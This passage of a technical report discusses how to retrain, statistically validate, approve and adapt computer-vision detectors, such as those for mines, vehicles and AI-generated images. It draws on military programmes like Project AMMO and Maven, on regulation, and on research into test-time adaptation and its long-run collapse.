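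Across nine test collections, the update raised RINE's average accuracy from 72.5% to 80.5% and SPAI's from 75.5% to 84.6%. With only a tenth of the new data, RINE achieved about two-fifths of its full gain, reaching 75.9%. A team with a few dozen examples of a new problem may therefore not need to wait for hundreds before retraining, although detectors could need more examples than classifiers do.

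The researchers imitated regular updates by retraining RINE on the data available by the end of each quarter of 2025. The table gives the AUROC for telling generated images from real ones, averaged over the nine collections.

| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Before any update | 0.837 |
| March | 0.872 |
| June | 0.908 |
| September | 0.902 |
| December | 0.910 |

Nearly all the gain came from the first two updates, and the September version was slightly worse than June's. On Echo-4o, one of the nine collections, AUROC fell by about five points in September. A newer version trained on more data is not always better, which is a reason to compare every candidate with the model in service.

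The March update also improved accuracy on images from generators released later, by about 26 points for Imagen 4 (released in May) and 13 points for Gemini 3 Pro (released in November). These figures are rough because the test has only about 31 images from each generator, but they suggest that learning some changes can prepare a detector for related ones.

The study tested each version on the same nine collections, so it measures accuracy on a fixed mixture of old and new images. It does not show how quickly a version loses accuracy after release, so it cannot be used to estimate the growth rate a in the interval formula.

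### How much replay was enough

Pantsios and colleagues also varied the amount of replay when updating RINE. The table gives accuracy on the images from recent generators, accuracy on Chameleon (a difficult collection of images found online), and average accuracy.

| Training data | Recent generators | Chameleon | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 71.7% | 79.6% | 72.5% |
| New data, no replay | 87.3% | 66.2% | 79.7% |
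| New data and 3% replay | 91.6% | 73.2% | 80.9% |
| New data and 5% replay | 92.1% | 78.6% | 80.5% |
| New data and 10% replay | 91.1% | 75.9% | 79.1% |

Retraining without replay raised average accuracy by seven points but lowered accuracy on Chameleon by 13, so a team that looked only at the average would have missed the forgetting. With 5% replay, accuracy on Chameleon was within about one point of its old level, and accuracy on the recent generators was at its highest.

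Doubling the replay to 10% reduced average accuracy, but AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.911. The model still ranked the images as well as before, so the fixed threshold of 0.5 probably no longer suited its scores. The same thing happened in a test with 30% of the new data, where AUROC on a collection of social-media images stayed at 0.962 while accuracy dropped from 81.5% to 73.3%. The researchers attribute this instability to poorly calibrated scores. A team should reset the threshold after every update, because a good candidate model can have low accuracy at the old one.

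The source of the new examples also mattered. Updating with only the team's own generated images, plus replay, raised average accuracy to 78.4% but lowered accuracy on Chameleon by 3.7 points and on the social-media images by 2.5. Updating with only the images from fact-checking articles gave a lower average, 77.8%, but improved accuracy on both sets. Combining the two sources gave the highest average. For a mine or vehicle detector, the nearest equivalent would be to combine staged photographs of a new disguise with failures from real surveys, since a detector updated with staged photographs alone may learn too much about the staging.

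### Project AMMO

The US Navy's Project AMMO is the best-documented military attempt to speed up model updates. Underwater drones search the seabed with sonar and cameras, onboard models pick out possible mines, and sailors review the images. In a 2024 Bloomberg report, Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, said the seabed in the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii. The models also have to keep up with changing enemy tactics.

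The Defense Innovation Unit chose five companies in 2022 to build software to monitor and retrain the models used on drones. Its *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* lists what the system needs to do: monitor models after deployment, get data back from the drones, retrain quickly, prepare the model for the drone's hardware, and support checks before redeployment. According to ExecutiveBiz, the Navy went through this cycle at an exercise in autumn 2023. It collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats, and sent the new models to operators.

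The DIU says the time needed to update a model fell from six months to a few days, as Verdict reported in June 2024. ExecutiveBiz reports a 97% reduction at the exercise, which would cut six months to five or six days. Part of the saving came from no longer having to take the drones out of the sea to install a new model. Bloomberg reports that crews can now send it remotely when a drone surfaces.

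The companies' own figures vary. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026), a blog post by one of the five companies, reports that retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment time from 6 months to 6 days. Latent AI, another of the five, advertises updates 18 times faster, which would cut six months to about ten days. The companies may be timing different parts of the process. The DIU's figure is better to use, although the DIU ran the project and so also has a reason to present it well.

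The Navy has kept paying for the work. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported an award that extended the project beyond mines. In April 2026 Domino won another contract, usually described as worth $99.7 million. The Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) shows that the Navy has committed about $16.6 million for the first year and the total reaches $99.7 million only if it uses four one-year extensions.

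Navy Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026), a Reuters story, links the Navy's contract with Domino to clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz. Domino's chief operating officer told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in a week instead of a year. His example was hypothetical, and a Navy spokesman could not immediately comment.

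All these figures measure speed rather than recall. Neither the DIU nor the Navy has published the share of mines that the models find before or after an update, or the number of false alarms. Campbell told Bloomberg that the technology halved search time and let the Navy use ten fewer sailors on missions that were two days shorter. A search can also become faster when the model misses mines, because people then have fewer images to review.

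Speed is still valuable if the updates work. With the disguise that costs 5,000 a day, cutting the time to make an update from 180 days to 6 would save 870,000. This assumes that the fast update corrects the problem as well as the slow one, and the public figures don't show whether it does. Both times are also counted from when someone notices the problem. If that takes a month, the total delay falls from about seven months to five weeks.

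### Maven's 90-day cycle

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps followed for the Maven Smart System, the software through which soldiers use Project Maven's detectors. The corps timed the cycle to its Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers practised finding targets and passing them to firing units. The corps could quickly see from each exercise whether the latest changes worked. The cycle covered the whole system, including maps and approval steps, so not every detector was necessarily retrained every 90 days.

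The corps had its algorithms retrained on a fixed schedule, but soldiers could also ask for a correction between exercises. Some told Probasco's team that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed. It still worked, but they knew it could do better, and the developers quickly improved it for a range of weather. Maven scored low in Ukraine before contractors retrained it on local images, which also suggests that such corrections can matter a great deal.

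Probasco gives no accuracy figures from before or after the weather correction and relies on interviews with people involved in the project. The account is good evidence that the arrangement was workable, but it doesn't show how much the detector improved. Weather is also an easy case for this kind of trigger. Soldiers can see snow falling and compare the detector's output with what they know is there, but they have no reason to complain about a missed vehicle that is hidden from them too.

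## Deciding whether an updated detector may enter service

Retraining can improve a detector on one type of terrain and make it worse on another, so someone has to decide whether each new version may replace the one in service. The approver can score the candidate on images its developers have not used, check its recall in every important condition, and compare it with the old model on the same targets. A candidate that passes can then run beside the old model on live images, with a way to switch back if it does badly. The quicker checks come first, so a poor candidate fails before anyone spends time testing it in the field.

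### A test set the developers have not used

A frozen test set is a set of labelled images that the team fixes in advance and keeps away from the developers. If developers can score their models on it, they will tend to pick versions that do well there by luck. Suppose they train 20 candidates, each with a true recall of 80%, and test them all on the same 500 targets. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best one will score about 83% on average. An approver who compared that score with the old model's 80% would see an improvement that doesn't exist. Real candidates make similar mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller, but it grows with the number of versions tried.

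Someone outside the development team should hold the test images, run the updated detector on them and report the results. The test images should also come from different places than the training data. For medical devices, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from several sites.

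A frozen set goes out of date because it contains no disguises that appeared after the team collected it. The team can add a new part whenever someone finds a new disguise and leave the older part unchanged, so that scores on that part remain comparable across detector versions. After many rounds of results, developers will have learned a good deal about the older part's contents, and the team can then release those images for training and collect replacements.

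### Minimum recall in each condition

A detector with good average recall can still fail at night or on dry grass, so the approver should set a minimum recall for each important condition before seeing any results. The sample for each condition must be large enough to show that the detector meets the minimum. If a candidate finds 85 of 100 night-time targets, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 91%, so the test doesn't show that it meets a minimum of 80%. Finding 340 of 400 gives the same 85%, but the plausible range is 81% to 88%, which is entirely above the minimum.

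A minimum can block a useful update if it is applied mechanically. In the earlier example, a candidate raised recall on dry grass from 35% to 70%. It would fail an 80% minimum, but rejecting it would leave a much worse model in service. It is more sensible to accept the candidate and tell deminers not to rely on it on dry grass. Evaluators should choose a version by comparing the candidate with the old model, then use the minimum to decide where people may rely on the chosen version.

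For the most dangerous targets, an approver may want evidence that the detector misses fewer than 5%. The simplest test requires it to find every one of n targets. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of passing would be 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4

The test therefore needs 59 targets with no miss. To show a miss rate below 1%, it would need 299.

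This test often rejects good detectors. A detector with a true miss rate of 2% is well within the limit but has only a 30% chance of finding all 59 targets. A larger test that allows a few misses gives the same confidence and rejects fewer good detectors.

| Misses allowed | Targets needed | Chance that a detector with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |

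The team must choose one row before the test and keep to it. If the team repeats the 59-target test with new targets each time a candidate fails, a detector with a 5% miss rate has a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Few current detectors could meet the rule on single images, and none of those in *SULAND v2* came close on unfamiliar terrain. The rule is more realistic for a complete system that records each mine many times, as long as the team scores results by mine, not by video frame.

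### Why 59 finds don't cover an untried disguise

The calculation treats the test targets as a random sample of the targets the detector will meet in use. If all 59 were bare mines on short grass in June, the result applies only to such mines in those conditions. It doesn't cover snow or disguises that weren't in the test.

Suppose the detector passes, and its true miss rate on bare targets is 4%. Opponents then cover a fifth of their targets in a way that always defeats the detector. The overall miss rate becomes 0.8 × 4% + 20%, or about 23%. The test result still holds for bare targets. Testing 5,900 bare targets instead of 59 would not have revealed the problem, because a larger sample reduces only the uncertainty that comes from chance.

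Because opponents don't choose disguises at random, the team should test each known disguise separately, with 59 targets for each if it needs the same assurance, and ask outsiders to invent new ones. If the outsiders try ten disguises and none fools the detector, the team has evidence about those ten and about how hard the detector is to fool, but it can't calculate a detection rate for an eleventh.

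### The same targets, old model and new

To compare two versions, the approver should run both on the same targets, with thresholds that give equal numbers of false alarms. Suppose that, out of 500 targets, the new model finds 40 that the old one missed and misses 25 that the old one found. The new model then finds 15 more targets overall.

| | New model finds | New model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
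| Old model finds | 375 | 25 | 400 |
| Old model misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 415 | 85 | 500 |

Recall rises from 80% to 83%, a net gain of 15 targets. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, looks only at the 65 targets on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The test compares the split with that expectation:

χ² = (40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225/65 = 3.46

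This gives a p-value of about 0.06, meaning that two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. An exact calculation gives about 0.08. An approver who ignored the pairing and compared 400/500 with 415/500 as if they came from different targets would get a p-value of about 0.22, because that method counts differences between targets as noise.

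The plausible range for the change in recall runs from a loss of 0.1 percentage points to a gain of 6.1, so a p-value of 0.06 doesn't mean that the models are equally good. The candidate narrowly fails a rule that an update must be a proven improvement, but it comfortably passes a rule that an update must not lose more than one point. The second rule suits an update made to fix a particular disguise, since the team can measure the benefit in a separate test on that disguise.

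Under the second rule alone, ten updates in a row could each lose one point of recall and still pass, leaving recall ten points lower. The approver should also compare each candidate with an older reference version. US medical device rules contain a similar safeguard. When a manufacturer seeks clearance by comparing its device with an existing one that has a change plan, the FDA requires a comparison with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

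With 1,000 targets and the same proportions, p would be below 0.01. The team should fix the number of targets in advance, because adding more until the result passes makes passing by chance more likely. It should also examine each of the 25 lost targets. If they are scattered over many sites and types, they may be borderline cases, but if 20 of them are half-buried mines of one type, the candidate has a new weakness that the net gain hides.

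### Running beside the old model

In a trial run, often called shadow mode, the candidate processes the same live images as the old model, but nobody acts on its output. The trial can expose problems that a stored test set cannot, such as a camera setting the developers didn't know about or a drone processor that is too slow for the model. It also measures false alarms on the ordinary mix of images, nearly all of which contain no targets.

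Reviewers need to check only the alerts on which the models disagree, because the paired test uses only targets that one model found and the other missed. Suppose that in a day's 10,000 images the old model raises 189 alerts and the new one raises 200, with 140 in common. That leaves 49 alerts from the old model alone and 60 from the new one, and checking these 109 images at five seconds each takes about nine minutes. The reviewers shouldn't know which model raised each alert. At 100 targets a day and the same rate of disagreement as before, five days would provide about 65 targets that only one model found, as many as the 500-target test.

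The trial does not reveal targets that both models miss, but planting targets can partly fill this gap. A week of results from June is also weak evidence of how the detector will perform in January, so the approver can set an expiry date on the approval and require another trial when the season changes.

### A way to go back

To return quickly to the old model, the team has to keep it together with its threshold and the exact software that prepares its images. A model that expects one image size can fail badly if the new software supplies another. A drone that is often out of contact should carry both versions. The team should also practise switching back before it has to.

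Someone must have the authority to order a return to the old model, and a written trigger makes that decision faster. For example, the team might switch back if, within a week, the new model misses three planted mines that the old one reliably found. The team should then recheck the ground the new model surveyed, since restoring the old model doesn't correct reports already sent.

Going back to the old model also brings back the weakness the update was meant to fix. If computing power allows, the team can run both models and accept an alert from either. In the example above, the two together find 440 of the 500 targets, or 88%, but raise more false alarms. At a lower threshold, the new model alone might find as many targets with the same number of false alarms, so the team should test that too.

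### Careful approval against fast updates

The old model stays in service while an updated one is tested. In *Sensing the Threat*, a 2026 paper, Shelby Pierson argues that the US approval system strikes the wrong balance between testing and timely updates. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images. She writes that approval processes "freeze models in time", so the models become outdated as opponents change their equipment and camouflage. She proposes approving retraining, updating and performance monitoring as part of the original authorization instead of reviewing each one later.

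Pierson's argument for faster approval is strongest when a detector must make fine distinctions. An analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, she notes, but choosing a target can require telling a T-72 from a T-90, and opponents modify both. Project Maven's early results in Ukraine also fit her argument. But she gives no figures for how long approvals take or how many updates they have delayed. She also reports that classification rules often keep developers from getting the images they need for retraining, which faster approval would not fix.

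Detectors are tested again after every change because retraining a neural network can alter every parameter, so a good result for the old version doesn't carry over to the new one. For example, the researchers who updated RINE, a classifier for AI-generated images, learned only from new tests that its September version was slightly worse than its June version.

Pierson would keep such tests. She wants permanent facilities for labelling, retraining and validation, and says that results used for targeting must hold across sensors, conditions and time. She disagrees with the present system mainly about whether officials should approve a particular model or a process for producing tested models.

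A rough calculation shows when a long test is worthwhile. The earlier disguise costs 5,000 a day, so waiting 14 days for a test would cost 70,000. Suppose one candidate in ten has a hidden fault that would cost 1,000,000 before anyone noticed it, and testing catches 80% of these faults. Testing then saves 80,000 on average, only slightly more than the wait costs. For a routine update that would remove losses of 2,000 a day, the wait costs only 28,000, so the test is clearly worthwhile. If the team can cut the test to two days, the wait costs only 10,000 even in the emergency caused by the disguise, so testing is worthwhile there too.

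Much of the delay in approving an updated detector comes from preparing the test, which the team can do before the update exists. If the labelled images, minimum scores and software are ready, scoring the update may take only hours. Preparing early matters most where retraining is already fast, as in Project AMMO, whose reported update time fell from months to days. In an emergency, the approver can also allow the update for two weeks only in places where the new disguise has appeared, while the trial continues elsewhere.

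The Pentagon has adopted a similar approach for defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026. The memo directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system, and allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. That exception is hard to apply to a retrained detector, because nobody can tell without testing whether retraining has created a new risk.

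### Medical devices: approving the plan in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves the kind of process Pierson wants. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can instead describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews as part of the device's original application. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission if it follows the plan's steps, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains.

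A predetermined change control plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will retrain, test and release each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version of the guidance, keeps this three-part structure. The plan must include the pass marks from the start. According to the FDA's 2024 text, a manufacturer that fails to meet them has departed from the plan, and selling the changed device would generally be illegal. Binding law governs the plans, although the guidance itself is not binding.

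A mine-clearance team could write a similar plan. It might allow retraining on new ground and new disguises of known mines, require at least 85% recall on five kinds of ground, and require a full review of any update that adds a new type of mine. The plan's weakness is that it covers only changes its writers foresaw. Tumours don't change their appearance to defeat a particular detector, so this method is easier to use in medicine than in a search for hidden vehicles.

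### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, they must also have protection against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail, which would include crafted patterns. If a system keeps learning in use, its provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

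The Act treats updates much as the FDA's plans do. After a "substantial modification", a provider must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. For many high-risk uses the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the EU process can involve less outside scrutiny than the American one.

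These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't mention wildlife surveys or mine clearance. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules. Article 15 would therefore not cover most of the detectors discussed so far, even after 2028.

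### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers weapons that select targets by themselves and weapons that help an operator select them. It doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to a detector on an unarmed survey drone.

The directive requires appropriate testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational testing, to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. This requirement is mainly meant to prevent the use of force against the wrong people or objects. An update that missed more camouflaged vehicles but attacked nothing by mistake might satisfy it, although the directive separately requires weapons to work as expected against opponents who adapt.

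The directive also requires senior officials to verify, before an autonomous weapon enters service, that tests have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. But a modified version needs new senior approval, both before formal development and before use, if its algorithms or the countermeasures it is expected to face differ substantially from those already approved. A new enemy disguise could therefore require two more approvals when a quick correction is most valuable. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals in cases of urgent military need.

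| | FDA change control plans | EU AI Act | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Medical devices with AI | High-risk systems, except military ones | Weapon systems, except unarmed platforms |
| Planned update | Manufacturer tests it under the authorized plan | Provider documents it in the first assessment | Military tests each change |
| New approval needed for | Significant changes outside the plan | Substantial modifications | Autonomous weapons that differ substantially from the approved version |
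| Status | Current guidance dates from August 2025 | High-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | President ordered a revision in June 2026 |

None of the three sets a minimum recall or a required number of test targets for an image detector. The manufacturer, provider or military tester has to choose both values and justify them.

The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. In a letter to Hegseth that month, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about a rapid revision and asked how the department would limit the risks if it shortened testing.

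Written rules also depend on people who know and apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and those from three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten were a small share of more than 300 projects. But without monitoring, the people using an updated detector won't know when to switch back to the old one.

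## Updating the model online from unlabelled images

Labelling, retraining and approval take days at best, but fog can arrive and clear in an hour. Online updating, which researchers call test-time adaptation, adjusts the model using the unlabelled images it is processing. In short tests, it usually recovers part of the accuracy lost to weather or poor image quality. But over long runs, many methods have made the model less accurate than it would have been without updating.

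### Three ways to learn without labels

The mildest method changes only how the network scales its internal values. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which compute

z = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here x is an internal value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation in training, and γ and β are trained parameters. Suppose the mean was 10 and the standard deviation 2 in clear weather, but in fog they fall to 6 and 1. A value of 7 is above average for fog, yet normalizing it with the old statistics gives (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, as if it were unusually low. Recomputing μ and σ from the current images gives (7 − 6)/1 = 1. If the program recomputes them from scratch for each batch, nothing carries over to the next one.

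Another method trains the model to be more certain. It minimises the entropy of the predictions,

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability given to class k. A confident two-class prediction of 0.95 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.20. An unsure one of 0.55 and 0.45 has an entropy of 0.69, almost the maximum for two classes. Tent, the best-known method of this kind, adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy. This works only if confident predictions are usually right, since the entropy is 0.20 whether the 0.95 belongs to the correct class or the wrong one.

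In the third method, the model learns from the confident outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself. Abedi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FogTTA*, use it to adapt a driving detector to fog. The copy, called the teacher, processes a mildly altered version of each image, and the program keeps its detections with scores of at least 0.3 as provisional labels, or pseudo-labels. A second copy, the student, trains to reproduce them on a version with heavy colour changes, blur and erased patches. The program then updates the teacher's parameters θ from the student's parameters φ:

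θ ← mθ + (1 − m)φ

With m = 0.999, the teacher moves a thousandth of the way towards the student at each step. The teacher also supplies the detections that people see.

### Why detectors are harder to update

A classifier makes one prediction per image, but a detector makes thousands, nearly all of them about background. *VLOD-TTA* (Belal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports about 8,400 candidate boxes per image for YOLO-World. If 200 of those boxes cover real objects, the other 98% are background, so average entropy mostly measures the detector's confidence about background.

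A missed object also gives the student nothing to learn from. It gets no pseudo-label, so training usually treats that part of the image as background. VCR, Lalla and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space*, prove a limit that includes this cost:

box error ≤ error against the teacher's boxes + error in the teacher's boxes + 2 × teacher's miss rate

If the teacher misses 30% of the objects, the last term is 0.6, on a scale where the largest possible box error is 2. The student cannot reduce that term by copying the teacher's boxes more closely. Lowering the score threshold for pseudo-labels recovers some missed objects but also lets in more false detections.

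The problem is worse when targets are rare. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that most earlier methods for detectors were developed on driving scenes or common objects, which supply many pseudo-labels per image. Engine defects and mines are sparser. Detectors also tend to process fewer images at a time than classifiers, which makes recomputed normalisation statistics less reliable. In their April 2026 survey, Deshmukh and colleagues described test-time adaptation as established for classifiers but "barely explored in detection".

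### What to change, how and when

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What, How, and When Should Object Detectors Update*, designed a method for detectors whose surroundings keep changing. They keep all the original parameters of a Faster R-CNN detector fixed and attach small extra layers, called adapters, to its backbone. The adapters have less than 1% as many parameters as the full model. At first they add nothing to its output, so the detector starts out unchanged.

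Before deployment, the program runs the detector on 2,000 training images and records the mean and variance of its internal features. During use, it keeps a running mean of the features from new images and adjusts the adapters to bring that mean back towards the recorded one. For a single feature, the loss is

(μ_train − μ_now)² / 2σ²

With a training mean of 10, a current mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2, the loss is 9/8, or about 1.1. It falls to zero when the two means are equal.

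The program also does this separately for the regions that the detector assigns to each class, ignoring regions with a background probability of 0.5 or more. Rare classes get more weight. If the detector has so far found 1,000 people and 10 buses, the weight is log(1,000/10) + 0.01, or about 4.6, for buses and 0.01 for people. With one type of backbone, aligning only whole images lowered the average mAP from 17.7 to 16.7, while also aligning the weighted classes raised it to 22.6.

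One version saves time by skipping adapter updates unless the gap between current and training features exceeds either 1.1 times the usual gap between two sets of training images or 1.05 times its recent average. Passing the second threshold suggests that conditions have just changed.

The researchers tested the method on COCO photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, one kind after another, and then on the undamaged photographs. They also tested it on computer-generated driving scenes in changing weather and light. The table gives mAP for the same backbone, and the speeds are from the COCO test.

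| Method | COCO average | Undamaged COCO, at the end | Driving scenes | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 17.7 | 43.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |
| Adapters, always updating | 22.6 | 42.3 | 40.4 | 9.5 |
| Adapters, with skipping | 21.6 | 41.2 | 40.6 | 17.7 |
| Teacher and student | 17.2 | 41.0 | 38.0 | 6.9 |
| ActMAD (aligns features, changes all parameters) | 13.9 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 8.3 |

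Both methods that changed all the parameters did worse on average than not updating. The adapters helped most where the unchanged detector was weakest. They raised mAP from 23.1 to 32.2 in the foggy driving scenes, but added only 0.3 under cloud, where the detector already scored 50.0. Skipping avoided about 88% of the updates on COCO and nearly doubled the speed, but the score fell by one point.

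### VLOD-TTA and overlapping boxes

VLOD-TTA, released in October 2025, updates detectors that accept class names as text. Belal and colleagues observed that a detector usually places many overlapping boxes with the same label on a real object, and fewer where the detection is false. They group these boxes and weight each box's entropy by its group's size raised to the power 1.1.

In one example, 167 boxes surround a real person, with a highest score of 0.14, and 45 boxes wrongly indicate a dog, with a highest score of 0.15. Ordinary entropy minimisation raised both sets of scores and produced a false dog detection. With weighting, only the person passed the threshold. If each set forms one group, weighting increases the person's share of the total from 79% to 94%. The method also tries 16 wordings for each class name and keeps the quarter that best match the image.

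VLOD-TTA changes only adapters and a small correction to the text, and it discards these changes after every image. Errors therefore cannot build up over time, but the model cannot keep anything useful from earlier images either. Updating for each image also cuts YOLO-World's speed from 89 images per second to 20.

The gains were largest on drawings and paintings and small on road scenes. Belal and colleagues suggest that road scenes contain many small objects with few overlapping boxes, which gives the weighting little information to use. A mine in a drone photograph would present the same difficulty.

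### Adapting to fog without the original data

The detector in VCR and colleagues' December 2025 work trains on a collection of unlabelled foggy images before it returns to use, so it is not updated online in the strict sense. It does not need the original training images.

The method adds two things to teacher-student training. First, a separate, pretrained model marks every area in the foggy images that looks like an object of any kind, and training encourages the detector's activations to concentrate in those areas. Second, a modified loss reduces the influence of background and doubtful pseudo-labels. On street scenes with artificial fog, mAP@50 was 25.2 with no adaptation and 46.9 with the full method. Most of the gain came from the older teacher-student method it builds on, which reached 45.0 by itself.

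A stronger detector needed much less adaptation. In October 2026, Abedi and colleagues reported that RF-DETR, which also did best on unfamiliar ground in the mine benchmark, scored 56.1 in artificial fog without adaptation. One pass over unlabelled foggy images raised this to 57.6, while training on labelled foggy images gave 60.8, so online updating achieved about a third of the gain from labels. The team measured the updated detector's score afterwards on separate images, so it does not show how the detector performed while it was adapting.

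| Study | Test images | Without updating | With updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belal and colleagues, YOLO-World | Comics | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| Belal and colleagues, YOLO-World | Low light | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| Belal and colleagues, YOLO-World | Cityscapes streets | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| Belal and colleagues, YOLO-World | BDD100K driving | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| VCR and colleagues, offline | Artificial fog | 25.2 | 46.9 |
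| Abedi and colleagues, RF-DETR | Artificial fog | 56.1 | 57.6 |

(The fog scores use a minimum overlap of 0.5, and the others are averages over stricter overlaps.)

RF-DETR without adaptation scored nine points higher in fog than the older detector with adaptation. The comparison is rough because the fog density may have differed between the two tests, but a team that can choose its detector should probably try a better one before online updating.

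### Slow collapse

All these tests were short. Yoo and colleagues' COCO sequence, one of the longer ones, had 80,000 images, which a camera taking one image per second would produce in less than a day. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested image classifiers on runs of 7.5 million images, which would take the same camera 87 days. One kind of artificial damage gradually gave way to another throughout each run. The researchers considered a model to have collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the same model without updates.

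| Method | Easy runs | Medium runs | Hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updating | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Normalisation statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA (teacher and student) | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA (selective entropy) | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for large changes) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (ETA with regular resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

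Tent ended up far less accurate than the unchanged model, even though it was designed to improve accuracy under this kind of damage. Tent minimises entropy, but a model can easily do that the wrong way, by giving every image the same class with complete certainty. Each confident error moves the model a little closer to doing this. Recomputing the normalisation statistics for each batch avoided the problem because no errors carried over to the next batch.

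RDumb restores the original parameters after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. ETA performs best after about 12,500 images, so each reset loses little accuracy. RDumb matched or beat the more elaborate methods on every benchmark that Press and colleagues tried. EATA, the only other entropy method in the table to stay above the unchanged model, collapsed when they switched to a different type of network. But with one of nine networks, RDumb scored 8.0% on the hard runs, compared with 9.3% for no updating.

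Detectors can deteriorate much sooner. Yoo and colleagues also tried DUA, a method that keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics instead of recomputing them for each batch. After about 12,500 driving images in cloud, fog, rain and darkness, the detector scored 21.1 mAP when it returned to clear weather, compared with 45.6 without updating.

### What researchers have tried since 2023

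Later work has made resets more selective. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when a drift measure suggests that its updates are doing harm, and improved on RDumb by two to three percentage points on the medium runs. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes a method that detects when predictions concentrate on a few classes. The method averages the model's raw outputs over a batch, converts the result to probabilities and computes their negative entropy, which for two classes is −0.69 with an even split and −0.20 with a 95:5 split. When this value rises above its recent average, the method restores the layers nearest the output, and more layers if the rise is large.

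On the hard runs, their method reached 22.2% accuracy, compared with 15.4% for the same base method with fixed resets and 1.3% without updating. On the easy runs, the figures were 51.4%, 49.7% and 33.9%. A classifier that is wrong on 78% of images, as theirs was on the hard runs, is still of little use. The warning signal would also need to change before it could work for mines, because a mine detector's predictions are always concentrated on background.

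*PeTTA*, the method in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023), tries to avoid resets by resisting change more strongly as the model moves away from its starting point. It beat RDumb at every reset interval in the paper's own tests, but did less well in newer tests on Press and colleagues' long benchmark. Lim and colleagues found it more accurate than the unchanged model but less accurate than methods with resets. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found it less accurate than the unchanged model, at about 13.5% compared with 16.8%.

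Sójka and colleagues also explain why a slowly changing teacher only delays collapse. With m = 0.999, the original parameters make up 37% of the teacher's average after 1,000 steps (0.999^1,000) and 0.7% after 5,000. The rest comes from students that trained on the teacher's mistakes. A worse teacher produces worse pseudo-labels, which make the next student worse.

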